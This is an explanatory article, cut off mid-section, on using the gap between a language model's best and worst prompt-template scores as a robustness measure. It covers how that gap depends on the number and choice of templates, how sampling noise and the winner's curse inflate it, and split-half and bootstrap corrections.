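# The gap between best and worst prompt as a measure of a language model's robustness, and its sensitivity to outlier prompts

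## What the gap between best and worst prompt measures

A language model takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it or replies to it. Researchers measure how well a model performs a task with a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers, often a thousand or more. The main result is usually accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Researchers also have to choose how to present the questions, including what instruction comes first, whether the label reads "Question:" or "QUESTION -", and whether the answer options are marked with letters or numerals. These choices don't change the questions themselves, but they can change the accuracy, sometimes by a lot. This effect is called prompt sensitivity, and a model that shows little of it is considered robust. A common way to measure it is to run the benchmark with several presentations and subtract the lowest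 accuracy from the highest. The result depends only on those two accuracies, however many presentations a researcher tries.

### Templates, items and template scores

A template is the fixed wording and formatting around each test question, or item. Some papers call it a prompt format or prompt variant. The template score is the share of items the model answers correctly when using that template. Twelve templates give twelve scores for the same model and items.

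*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) lists two templates that differ only in spacing, for a task from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks with human-written instructions. Each template has one line for the input and one for the output, with curly brackets marking where the text goes. One has a space after each double colon (`input:: {}` and `output:: {}`), and the other does not (`input::{}` and `output::{}`). Accuracy was 0.418 with the spaces and 0.616 without them, a difference of nearly 20 percentage points.

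Sclar and colleagues chose that pair to show how large the effect can be, and they concede elsewhere that a double colon is an unusual separator. They also made 30 such single changes (a space, a separator, a switch to capitals) on each of 53 tasks. Most had little effect, though a few had a large one. About 11% of the changes moved accuracy by 5 points or more when an item counted as correct if the model gave the right option the highest probability among the valid options. The figure was 24% under a stricter rule, which compares the opening of the model's output with the expected answer.

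A template score is the proportion of items a model gets right under one template, which hides some of the effect of wording. Two templates can have the same score even if the model got different questions right under each, so the gap between scores can be zero when individual answers still depend on the template. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, had people mark a model's answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, under twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the verdict was the same under all twelve. For the rest, at least one template turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, and such changes can cancel out in the average.

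### The spread, and the reasons for reporting it

Sclar and colleagues gave the subtraction an exact definition. Let $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ be a set of plausible templates, $\mathcal{D}$ a set of items, and $m(p_i, \mathcal{D})$ the score of template $p_i$ on those items. The performance interval is

$$\left[\min_i m(p_i, \mathcal{D}),\ \max_i m(p_i, \mathcal{D})\right]$$

and the spread is its width:

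$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, \mathcal{D}) - \min_i m(p_i, \mathcal{D}).$$

If scores are written as fractions, a spread of 0.20 is a gap of 20 percentage points in accuracy. Sclar and colleagues mostly use accuracy as the metric $m$, but the definition would also work for the length or formality of the output.

Statisticians call this quantity the range, and often use "spread" more loosely for any measure of how scattered a set of values is. "Dispersion" is the safer word for that general idea, since it reserves "spread" for the exact meaning above.

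The definition depends on which templates count as "plausible". Sclar and colleagues wanted templates that all meant the same thing and that an ordinary user might write without trying to make the model fail. They therefore wrote a small grammar that generates templates from parts. A field consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. The grammar can vary the separator, the capitalisation of the descriptor, whatever comes between two fields, and the numbering of answer options, but it cannot swap a descriptor for a synonym. The researchers also held constant the worked examples that precede each item in the prompt, and their order, so that only the formatting varied.

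Papers seldom explain how their template was chosen, on the assumption that the choice matters little compared with variation between data points or models. Sclar and colleagues argue for reporting the interval because, if that assumption is wrong, researchers may credit an improvement to better training data or a larger model when part of it came from a change of template. Using one fixed template for every model doesn't solve this, because the template may suit some models better than others, and a single score doesn't show which. Sclar and colleagues took pairs of templates and checked whether the better one for one model was also the better one for a second model. Across three pairs of models, the order held in 56% to 61% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

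They were also thinking of users, who may settle on a bad template without knowing it. The lower end of the interval shows roughly how well the model would perform for them. They considered this important for socially sensitive uses, such as classifying stereotypes, and for claims that a model has some general ability, which should hold when the punctuation changes. They did not ask everyone to report a range, and they considered it valid for a developer to build a system around one template that works well enough. That seems right, since the system will never use the other templates and the gap between them won't affect its users.

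### The first results, and the measure since then

The first experiment in the 2023 paper covered 53 tasks, 19 multiple choice and 34 classification, with 1,000 items each. For each task, Sclar and colleagues drew ten templates at random from the grammar and computed the spread separately for each model, with one and with five worked examples in the prompt. The models came mainly from the openly available LLaMA-2 and Falcon families. The median spread was 7.5 accuracy points. In a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting and at least 9 points in every Falcon setting, and several tasks had spreads above 70 points. Larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions) did not eliminate the spread.

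Half of the spreads were no larger than the median of 7.5 points, though people tend to remember the 70-point cases from the same data. Both figures depend on the number of templates. Sclar and colleagues call their results a lower bound because an eleventh template could widen the gap but never narrow it, and they went on to search among 320 templates per task.

These figures describe models from 2023. Hua and colleagues later tested seven newer models, including LLaMA-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with twelve templates each. They found much smaller differences between templates when a second language model judged whether each answer had the right meaning, and they attributed much of the earlier sensitivity to rigid scoring rules. None of their seven models is a leading system in late 2026 either. The 2023 paper's measure has lasted, but its 7.5-point figure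 should not be used as an estimate for a current model.

Researchers still use that measure under various names. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, call it "prompt-perturbation spread" and compute it over four templates for ten small models and five benchmarks. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares children and image-and-text models on cognitive tasks, calls the gap between the best and worst prompt configurations $\Delta_{\max}$. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) plots the gap as a dashed line from the worst template to the best and treats the line's length as the model's overall sensitivity to prompt variation. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, report results for the best, worst and average template for models they trained to be less sensitive. After every training method they tried, a gap of 40% to 57% of performance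 remained between the best and worst templates. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, and their main metric was Rouge-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's word sequence the output reproduces, so the percentages do not translate into accuracy points.

Karmakar and Chatterjee's results also show why a spread should be reported with its task. Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, had a spread of 0.028 on a benchmark of positive and negative film reviews, which would make it one of the steadiest models in their sample. On a benchmark for classifying news stories by topic, its spread was 0.610. The model has no single spread, because a spread is measured for a model on a set of items with a set of templates, and changing any of the three can change it.

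### What a reader may want to know

People come to the number with different questions, and the spread does not serve them equally well.

Some readers want to know how badly a model can perform, perhaps because they are about to release a product in which users write their own prompts. They want the lowest template score, which is one end of the performance interval and can't be recovered from the spread alone. A spread of 0.26 could mean scores from 0.62 to 0.88 or from 0.10 to 0.36. The interval is therefore more useful than its width, and reporting it takes no extra work.

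A falling spread can mislead for the same reason. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared training in which each model update used a single template with training in which each update mixed all the templates of an example. Mixing gave the narrower spread, mainly because the best template got worse, while the worst one gained little by comparison. Judged by the spread alone, mixing looks better for robustness, but it offers little benefit to a user stuck with a poor template.

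Others want to know how much wording usually matters. For example, a researcher who has run a benchmark once, with a template that seemed reasonable, may wonder how far the result would have moved with a different reasonable template. That depends on where most of the template scores lie, and the spread between the best and worst scores contains almost no information about this. Zuev (2016), in the lecture notes *Statistical Inference*, writes that the range "ignores most of the data and is very sensitive to outliers", and defines an outlier as an observation distant from the others in the sample.

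In an appendix, Sclar and colleagues argue that the spread is a clear advance on a single score, but caution that two sets of scores can share a range and still differ greatly in how likely each score is. Suppose one model scores near 0.80 on eleven templates, with a high of 0.83, and 0.35 on a twelfth, while another model's twelve scores are evenly spaced from 0.35 to 0.83. Both have a spread of 0.48, but a template picked at random will usually score about 0.80 with the first model and could score almost anywhere in the range with the second. After the caution, Sclar and colleagues plot the full distribution of scores for 30 tasks. The definition has been repeated more widely than the caution, perhaps because only the definition is in the main text.

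A third group of readers is comparing two models and wants to know whether another template would reverse the result. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing only the character that separates the worked examples could put any of the tested models in the lead. The size of each model's spread is not enough to tell whether the order reverses in a given case. If the two performance intervals do not overlap, no template in the test reverses it. If they do overlap, the two models' scores have to be compared template by template. One model might beat the other by 0.02 under every template while both vary between 0.60 and 0.85, so the order never changes despite the large spreads. Two models with small spreads and nearly equal averages might still swap places often.

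### Two invented models

An example illustrates the difference between these questions. Suppose a researcher tests two models, A and B, on the same benchmark with the same twelve templates. The scores below are invented. Each list runs from lowest to highest, so scores at the same position in the two lists may belong to different templates.

| Model (invented) | Twelve template scores, lowest to highest | Spread |
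|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35, 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.81, 0.81, 0.81, 0.82, 0.82, 0.83 | 0.83 − 0.35 = 0.48 |
| B | 0.62, 0.65, 0.67, 0.70, 0.72, 0.74, 0.76, 0.78, 0.80, 0.83, 0.85, 0.88 | 0.88 − 0.62 = 0.26 |

A's spread is almost twice as large as B's, so by this measure A is much less robust. But removing the one template on which A scored 0.35 reduces its spread from 0.48 to 0.05, because the remaining eleven scores run from 0.78 to 0.83. No single template has that much influence on B's spread, because B's scores rise in steps of 0.02 or 0.03 from lowest to highest.

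The spread ranks B as more robust than A, which is defensible for someone who worries about the worst case, because A scored 0.35 on one template and B never scored below 0.62. For someone who wants to know how much the choice of template usually matters, the order is backwards. Eleven of the twelve templates give nearly the same result with A, whereas the choice always matters with B, and scores can differ by 20 points or more between a good template and a bad one.

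The template at 0.35 is an outlier template, meaning that its score is far from nearly all the others. Whether it should decide the comparison depends on what produced that score. Zuev notes that an outlier may come from real variability in the data or may indicate a measurement error, and either could explain a template's score. The spread is 0.48 whether the model really fails on that template or answers correctly in a form that the scorer, the rule or model that marks each output as correct or incorrect, does not recognise.

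## How the gap depends on which and how many templates are tested

Model A's spread of 0.48 depends on a single template, so it depends on whether the researcher tested that template. Suppose the researcher had tested both models on the same four of the twelve templates, picked at random. Two thirds of the possible sets leave out A's bad template. In all of those, A's spread is 0.05 or less, B's is 0.06 or more, and A looks more robust. In the remaining third, A's spread is at least 0.45 and B looks more robust. Averaged over all 495 possible sets, the two models' spreads are almost equal, at about 0.18, but no single set gives A a spread close to that.

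### Why more templates give a wider gap

Adding templates can widen the gap but never narrow it, as long as the earlier templates keep their scores. If a researcher goes from ten randomly chosen templates to twenty, the gap stays the same only if the highest and lowest of the twenty scores were both among the first ten. Ignoring ties, the chance of that is 10/20 × 9/19, or about 24%, so the gap grows about three times in four.

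How much it grows depends on how the scores are distributed. The standard reference case is the normal distribution, the bell curve, in which most scores lie near the mean and extreme ones are rare. For $n$ scores drawn from a normal distribution, the expected spread is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of how far scores typically lie from their mean. Statisticians call the multiple $d_2(n)$, and SAS's *On using the range to estimate the variability of small samples* (2024) gives the formula

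$$d_2(n) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left[1 - \Phi(x)^n - (1 - \Phi(x))^n\right] dx,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normal score with mean 0 and SD 1 falls below $x$. The formula is easier to follow than it looks. A point $x$ lies between the lowest and highest scores unless all $n$ scores are below it, which has probability $\Phi(x)^n$, or all are above it, which has probability $(1 - \Phi(x))^n$. The bracket is therefore the chance that the gap covers $x$, and adding up that chance over all points gives the gap's average length.

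Harter (1960) computed the average range for samples of 2 to 100 in *Tables of Range and Studentized Range*. The first three multiples in the table below come from Minitab's reference page *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()*, and the last two come from SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data*. The third column shows each multiple multiplied by an SD of 0.04.

| Number of templates | Expected spread, in SDs | Expected spread if the SD is 0.04 |
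|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.06 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 3.73 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 6.07 | 0.24 |

An SD of 0.04 is realistic for an older model. Sclar and colleagues ran LLaMA-2-7B on 30 tasks with 500 formats each and found a median SD of about 0.04. Some of that variation is noise, because they scored each format on only 250 items. For such a model, the expected gap between the best and worst template triples when the number of templates rises from four to 500, even though the model is the same.

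The gap grows slowly as more templates are tested, roughly with the logarithm of their number, according to *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025). The range of a normal sample keeps growing with sample size, while the SD approaches a fixed value, and this is one reason the article rates the range below other measures of variation. Accuracy, however, is limited to between 0 and 1, and a finite list of templates has a true spread, the one over the whole list. Leaving noise aside, testing only part of the list gives a gap no larger than that.

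Factories have long used these multiples in reverse, to estimate the SD from the range. As SAS describes, inspectors who measure five or fewer items at a time divide the range by $d_2(n)$, because the range can be found without a calculator. The same division shows why spreads from studies that test different numbers of templates aren't directly comparable. A spread of 0.10 implies an SD of about 0.049 over four templates, as many as Karmakar and Chatterjee used, but about 0.031 over the twelve that Hua and colleagues used.

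This conversion is reliable only when the scores are close to normally distributed. Model A's twelve scores give an estimated SD of 0.48 ÷ 3.26, or about 0.147. Without the bad template, the other eleven give 0.05 ÷ 3.17, or about 0.016, so no single SD describes the model well.

Even when scores are normally distributed and two studies test the same number of templates, their gaps can differ by chance. According to Minitab's table, the gap between the best and worst of ten scores varies from sample to sample with an SD of about 0.80 times the SD of the scores. If the scores have an SD of 0.04, the expected gap for ten templates is 0.12, but one study could easily get 0.09 and another 0.15.

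### When a few templates fail badly

If scores were normally distributed, a template as bad as A's worst one would almost never appear. A score five SDs below the mean turns up about once in 3.5 million draws, and A's worst template is much further than that below the mean of the other eleven, using the SD of those eleven. Such a model is better described as scoring nearly the same on most templates and failing badly on a small share of them.

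Suppose 2% of all plausible templates fail. A template drawn at random avoids failure with probability 0.98, and $n$ independent draws all avoid it with probability $0.98^n$. The chance of including at least one failing template is therefore

$$1 - 0.98^n,$$

which comes to 8% for 4 templates, 18% for 10, 33% for 20 and 87% for 100.

In the normal case, each extra batch of templates widens the gap by a small, predictable amount. When the gap comes from rare outliers, it stays small until a failing template enters the set, then jumps by perhaps 40 points, and further templates hardly change it. The number of templates therefore mainly determines how likely the researcher is to see a failure. If two people each draw ten templates for the same model, there is about a 30% chance that only one of them draws a failing template. That person would report a gap near 0.48 and the other a gap near 0.05,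 though neither had made a mistake.

Finding no failures in a small set of templates is therefore poor evidence that none exist. If 2% of templates fail, a researcher needs to test 149 random ones for a 95% chance of including at least one that fails. Even if 22% of plausible templates failed, a random set of twelve would miss them all about one time in twenty.

The calculation assumes independent draws, but templates often share parts. Sclar and colleagues compared the accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B across formats grouped by a single feature, using 500 formats and 31 tasks. In 22% of tasks, at least two choices of separator gave ranges of accuracy that did not overlap, even after allowing for fairly wide variation within each group. The same was true of numbering style, such as letters or Roman numerals, in 10% of tasks, and of capitalisation in none. Testing twenty templates that all use a colon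 will therefore not reveal failures caused by a different separator, any more than testing one would.

Based on the same 500 formats, testing 20 formats instead of 10 should widen the spread by at least 5 accuracy points on about 17% of tasks, so ten formats miss a substantial part of the gap on those tasks. If scores were normal with an SD of 0.04, the average gain would be 2.6 points. The 17% figure doesn't show whether scores are normal, because a task with normal scores and a large SD would also gain 5 points fairly often.

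### How FormatSpread searches for the extremes

Testing 320 formats in full on a task with 1,000 items takes 320,000 model calls. Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread to find the best and worst formats with a fraction of those calls.

FormatSpread draws a random sample of formats that are equivalent to the original under the grammar already described. The grammar also has rules to keep the formats natural. If two separators are the same in a task's original format, they must change together. A line break can't follow a label unless line breaks also divide the fields. When the option labels change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes too, so that it doesn't refer to options that no longer exist.

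The search then treats each format as an arm in a multi-armed bandit problem, which is named after slot machines. A gambler faces many machines with unknown payouts and must choose which to play next, balancing those that have paid well against those that have hardly been tried. Here, pulling an arm means running the model on a small batch of new items with that format, and the reward is the number of correct answers. The unknown quantity is the format's accuracy on the full benchmark.

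FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling to choose which prompt format to test next. For each format it keeps a beta distribution, a curve over the possible accuracies from 0 to 1, whose two parameters work like counts of right and wrong answers. All formats start from the accuracy of the task's original format. If that was 0.75, each begins at Beta(15, 5), as if the model had already answered 15 items correctly and 5 incorrectly. In every round, the algorithm draws a random accuracy from each format's curve and runs the next batch with the format that drew the highest. It then adds the results to that format's counts. Twelve right answers in a batch of 20 would turn Beta(15, 5) into Beta(27, 13), with a mean of 0.675. A format with few results has a wide curve, so it sometimes produces a high draw and gets another trial. A format that keeps scoring badly is soon rarely picked.

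The algorithm uses the first half of its budget to find the best format in this way. It uses the second half to find the worst, now picking the format with the lowest draw in each round. The counts from the first half carry over, so the second search starts with some information about every format already tried.

Sclar and colleagues compared Thompson sampling with two alternatives, using 320 formats, 31 tasks and a budget of 51,200 calls. Thompson sampling found a pair of formats whose true accuracy gap was within 1 point of the gap between the best and worst of all 320. Dividing the calls equally among the formats came within 4 points. The other alternative was Upper Confidence Bound, a bandit method that picks the format with the highest estimated accuracy plus a bonus for having few trials. It came within only 11 points.

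They did not use a simpler search that starts from one format and keeps making small improvements, because small changes did not seem to affect accuracy gradually. For 24 tasks they built chains of three formats, each differing from the previous one by a single change. If the effects were gradual, accuracy would usually rise or fall steadily along a chain. It did so in about a third of the chains, as often as if the three scores had been in random order.

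The search uses most of its calls on formats that look extreme and few on the rest, so its data are a poor basis for estimating the median or the SD. A budget of 40,000 calls could fully evaluate only 40 formats, but the spread the search finds with that budget is approximately that of 320 formats. Comparisons with another study's spread should therefore treat it as the spread of 320 formats.

Sclar and colleagues used that budget on 53 tasks, with one worked example in the prompt, to test two models that were expensive to run at the time. GPT-3.5 cost under $10 per task on average.

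| Model | Median spread | Mean spread | A quarter of tasks at or above | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.171 | 0.221 | 0.292 | 0.876 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.064 | 0.110 | 0.148 | 0.562 |

These results are old, and the two rows aren't directly comparable. The researchers scored LLaMA-2-70B by the probabilities it gave to the valid options. GPT-3.5's owner did not release those probabilities, so for GPT-3.5 they used the stricter rule, which checks the start of the output.

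LLaMA-2-70B's largest gap was on a task with a title, four sentences and two choices, where its best format scored 0.92 and its worst 0.04. On another task, the best and worst of 320 formats both scored 0.48. The best and worst scores alone don't show how many formats scored near 0.04 on the first task.

### Searching for failures and sampling what users write

A search of this kind is useful for finding out how badly a model can do within a given set of formats. It doesn't show how often users will run into the problem. That depends on how often they write prompts like the failing ones, which random sampling from a grammar doesn't measure. If 2% of formats fail, they might account for one in a thousand user prompts when they all use a strange separator, or one in ten when they include a popular layout.

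An estimate of what users experience should use templates from users, such as prompts they have already sent or instructions people write for the task without seeing anyone else's. Common layouts then appear more often than strange ones. Such a sample can easily miss a rare failure, as the 2% calculation shows, so a developer worried about rare failures may reasonably search for them as well. The spread found by that search should be reported separately, since only the spread across user templates reflects ordinary use.

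Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, used a search designed to find only the best of roughly 175 instructions per task for four OpenAI models. They tested every instruction on ten items, the best 100 on another ten, and the best ten of those on the remaining items. This is a sensible way to choose an instruction for a product, and they advise checking the chosen instruction on new items. But it gives no usable minimum score, because it drops the worst instructions after ten or twenty items.

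### Who decides what is plausible

Every figure so far depends on someone's list of plausible templates. For FormatSpread, Sclar and colleagues took the separators and spacers from formats people had written, but they acknowledge that some are more unusual than others, including a spacer made of the word "sep" in angle brackets. Some combinations are odder than their parts. For example, the grammar may put a semicolon straight after a passage that already ends in a full stop. Sclar and colleagues report large spreads both with and without such cases.

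Their list of best and worst formats also suggests that unusual formats are not necessarily the low-scoring ones. On a task about classifying stereotypes, LLaMA-2-70B's best format had double colons after both labels and scored 0.84. On a task about comments, its worst format was the ordinary `Comment: {}, Answer: {}`, which scored 0.48, while the best scored 0.84. Removing the unusual formats would not reliably remove the low scores, and it could remove some of the high ones.

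A reworded template may no longer ask for the same thing. Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write more than 200 new instructions per task, and a member of the team then read all of them. About 90% were valid on LMENTRY, a benchmark of simple language tasks such as writing a word without a certain letter, and about 84% on BIG-bench Hard, a set of more difficult tasks. The share of valid instructions also depended on how the model was asked to write them. On LMENTRY, it was 96% when the model first described the task and then wrote instructions for it, but 79% when the work was split into three separate requests.

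Those rates are good enough for most purposes, but not for a statistic that depends on the lowest score. Ten unchecked instructions have about a 65% chance of including an invalid one at the LMENTRY rate, and about 82% at the BIG-bench Hard rate. If an invalid instruction describes a different task, the model can score badly by following it correctly, and that score becomes the minimum used to compute the gap.

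Mizrahi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that checking instructions by hand may be unnecessary, because removing the invalid ones barely changed how their models ranked. The rankings before and after removal had correlations of 0.95 to 0.99, where 1 would mean an identical order. They left one LMENTRY task out of the comparison because its scoring script seemed to contain an error. They ranked the models by maximum score, average score and a combination of the two. A few invalid instructions with low scores hardly affect an average over some 200 and can't affect a maximum. They did not use the minimum score, so their result gives no reason to skip the check when reporting the gap between the best and worst prompts.

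Human checks also have limits. A second annotator judged 375 of the instructions and agreed with the first on 95% of those for LMENTRY and 92% of those for BIG-bench Hard. Nearly all the instructions were valid, so even two careless annotators would agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.77 for LMENTRY and 0.49 for BIG-bench Hard (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). The BIG-bench Hard figure is only moderate, and the validity of some instructions is a matter of opinion.

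Sensitivity to wording also appears with instructions written by people, so bad machine-made paraphrases are not its only cause. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 14 other tasks with 7 to 12 human-written instructions each, and on many of these tasks the ranking of models changed considerably from one instruction to another.

A rewrite can easily change more than intended. In a more recent example, *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had a model replace words with synonyms in the benchmark questions themselves, while instructing it to preserve the meaning and any specialist terms. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Only the first is the established name of his theory, so a student who knew the theory might hesitate over the second. Across 23 models, synonym substitution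 lowered accuracy on that benchmark by an average of 7.7 points, against 1.6 points for changes to sentence structure alone. Some of the larger drop may come from questions that became harder. Templates rarely contain specialist terms, but replacing "classify" with "discuss" in an instruction also changes the task.

### Fixing the templates beforehand

Because the gap depends so much on the set of templates, researchers should write down, before seeing any scores, which population the templates come from (a grammar, machine-made paraphrases or prompts from users), how many they will use, and whether they will draw them at random or search for them. Otherwise it is too easy to keep adding templates until the gap looks large, or to stop while it still looks small.

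It is also better to check whether templates are valid before seeing their scores. Someone who knows that a template scored 0.35 is more likely to call it unnatural, and will probably overlook the same odd punctuation in a template that scored 0.83. If a problem is found only after scoring, it is fairest to apply the same test to every template and report the spread with and without those that fail.

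Spreads should be compared only at equal numbers of templates, and preferably with the same templates for every model. If one study used twelve templates and another used four, a researcher can draw many random sets of four from the twelve and compute the spread of each. The average of these spreads can then be compared with the spread from the four-template study. The individual spreads should be reported too, because for a model like A none of them is near the average.

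## How much of the gap is sampling noise

Model A's eleven ordinary templates scored between 0.78 and 0.83. If the benchmark has only 250 items, a gap of 0.05 could easily appear even among equally good templates. The items are a small sample of the similar questions someone could have written, and any sample will happen to suit some templates better than others. Another 250 items would give slightly different scores, and probably a different best and worst template.

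### Why the highest and lowest scores lie too far apart

The items usually happen to suit the template with the highest score and not the one with the lowest, which raises the top score, lowers the bottom one and so widens the gap. Statisticians call the error at the top the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect for leaderboards, the public tables that rank models by benchmark score. Among equally good models, scores near the top are too high on average and scores near the bottom are too low.

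Let $X_i$ be the measured score of template $i$, and $\mu_i$ the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar items. Each measured score is right on average, but

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i X_i\right] \ge \max_i \mu_i \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_i X_i\right] \le \min_i \mu_i.$$

The highest measured score is at least as high as the measured score of the truly best template, and it is higher whenever another template beats that one by chance. The reverse is true of the lowest measured score. The measured gap for a given set of templates is therefore too wide on average, whether or not the templates really differ.

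The bias is largest when the templates are nearly equal, because chance then determines which score highest and lowest. It is small when one template scores far from the rest. A's bad template, at 0.35, would come last on almost any selection of items, so its score is hardly biased. Noise can produce a gap of 0.05 and sometimes 0.10, but not one of 0.45 on a benchmark of reasonable size.

A study with few templates and few items has both this upward bias and the downward bias from missing extreme templates, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel.

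Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much choosing the best-scoring prompt inflates its score. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of items. The final score on that set exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The models reused the same items for successive decisions, so a researcher who compares a fixed list of templates once may see a smaller effect.

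### Noise between templates tested on the same items

Researchers normally test every template on the same items, which removes much of the noise. If the 250 items happen to be hard, every template's score falls and the gap stays about the same. Only items that the model gets right under one template and wrong under the other affect the difference between two scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends paired comparison of this kind for models and gives the variance of the difference on one item as

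$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B).$$

For templates, $A$ and $B$ are 1 if the model answers the item correctly under the corresponding template and 0 if it doesn't. The more often the model answers the same items correctly under both templates, the larger the covariance and the smaller the noise.

Suppose all templates are equally good, and 20% of items change between right and wrong from any one template to any other. Changes in the two directions are then equally likely. Each item contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the difference, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.20. Over 250 items, the difference between two template scores has a standard error (the SD it would have over repeated selections of items) of

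$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20}{250}} = 0.028.$$

The SD of 0.028 combines the errors of two templates. If those errors are independent and equally large, each template contributes half the variance, so its own SD is $0.028/\sqrt{2} = 0.020$. Multiplying 0.020 by the expected range of 10 or 500 standard normal scores gives the gap between best and worst template expected from noise alone.

| Items | Noise per template (SD) | Expected spread, 10 equal templates | Expected spread, 500 equal templates |
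|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 250 | 0.020 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

A researcher who tests 500 equally good templates on 250 items should expect a gap of 12 points between the best and the worst. The expected gap falls to 6 points with 1,000 items and 3 points with 4,000.

The calculation assumes that template errors are roughly normal, equally large, and independent once shared item difficulty has cancelled. Independence is the assumption least likely to hold for a long list of templates. Two templates that differ by one space probably agree on more items than two with different separators. A set of 500 formats from one grammar contains many such near-copies, so noise would spread their scores by less than 0.12. Normality becomes doubtful when accuracy is close to 0 or 1, or when only a few items change.

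The 20% disagreement rate is invented, but a researcher can calculate the real one from the stored answers. Wang found that for many pairs of models on many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference is close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy of one of them. At an accuracy of 0.72, that is about 0.20. Two templates for one model may well agree more often than two models do. In the hand-marked answers of Hua and colleagues, 27% of questions changed verdict at least once over twelve templates, so two templates must have disagreed on between 4.5% and 15% of questions on average. With 250 items, disagreement rates in that range would produce a spread of 0.03 to 0.06 over twelve equally good templates.

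At the 20% rate, sampling noise alone would produce an expected spread of about 0.06 among eleven templates. The 0.05 spread among A's eleven ordinary templates is therefore no evidence that they differ.

### Choosing on one half of the items and scoring on the other

The simplest remedy is to choose the templates and measure the gap on different items. The researcher randomly splits the items in half, finds the best and worst templates on the first half, and subtracts the worst template's score from the best template's score on the second. Swapping the halves gives another estimate, and averaging over a few hundred random splits makes the result less dependent on any one split. This needs no extra model calls, because the model is not retrained between halves. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that a prompt should give the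 same answer to an item whichever part of the data the item falls in, provided the model's output is not random.

With ten equally good templates and 125 items in each half, the expected gap between the best and worst templates on the first half is about 0.09. On the second half, the same two templates differ by 0 on average, with a standard error of 0.04. A single split may well give a negative gap, which should stay in the average because dropping it would restore the upward bias.

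Xu and colleagues split the items in each of 14 benchmarks into two halves 200 times, comparing models instead of prompt templates. On average, the top model's score on one half differed by 2.38 points from its score on the other.

The second half of the items gives an unbiased estimate of the gap between the two templates chosen using the first half. Those templates may not be the true best and worst, so the estimate is on average somewhat lower than the true spread. It can also be imprecise. When Hu and Tang scored a starting instruction and a revised one on 64 unused items, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Repeating the split doesn't fix this imprecision, because every split uses the same limited set of items.

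### Resampling the items

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary with different items by resampling the existing ones. From 250 items, the researcher draws 250 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes every template's score. All templates must be scored on the same drawn items, because drawing separately for each template would destroy the pairing and make the differences between templates look much noisier than they are. If several items share a passage, the researcher should draw whole passages instead of single items.

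A few thousand bootstrap draws give a reasonable range of uncertainty for the gap between two templates chosen in advance. They don't correct the spread between the best and worst templates, because the measured scores already contain sampling noise and resampling adds more. Ten equally good templates tested on 250 items have a true spread of 0, but their expected measured spread is 0.06 and their expected bootstrap spread is about 0.09.

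Xu and colleagues use a version that draws fewer items than the benchmark contains, because the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable when entries are tied or nearly tied. From $N$ items it draws $m$, for which they use $N^{0.9}$ rounded down, or 143 out of 250. In each of $B$ draws, the method finds the entry at rank $k$ and compares its score in that draw with its score on all the items. The estimated bias at that rank is

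$$\hat{b}(k) = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}} \cdot \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \left( \hat{\tau}^{(b)}_{(k)} - \hat{\tau}_{(k)} \right),$$

where $\hat{\tau}^{(b)}_{(k)}$ is the score in draw $b$ of the entry that ranks $k$th in that draw, and $\hat{\tau}_{(k)}$ is the same entry's score on all $N$ items. The square root scales the result back to the noise level of the full benchmark. For templates, the researcher would compute the bias at the first and last ranks and subtract each from the score at that rank, which lowers the best score and raises the worst.

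In a simulation based on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, this correction reduced the average overstatement of the winner's score from 1.41 points to 0.21. Xu and colleagues warn that it can leave some bias or correct too much when the real differences are about as large as the noise, and such small differences are probably common among templates. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) combines repeated held-out splits with item resampling for prompts found by a search, and the average error of its estimates stayed between −0.09 and −0.03 points. That method estimates the performance of a selected prompt, so it would need to be adapted to estimate the gap between two prompts.

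### Subtracting the noise variance

A researcher who wants to know how much the templates really differ overall, and not which is best, can subtract the noise. The variance between measured template scores is, on average, the true variance plus the noise variance:

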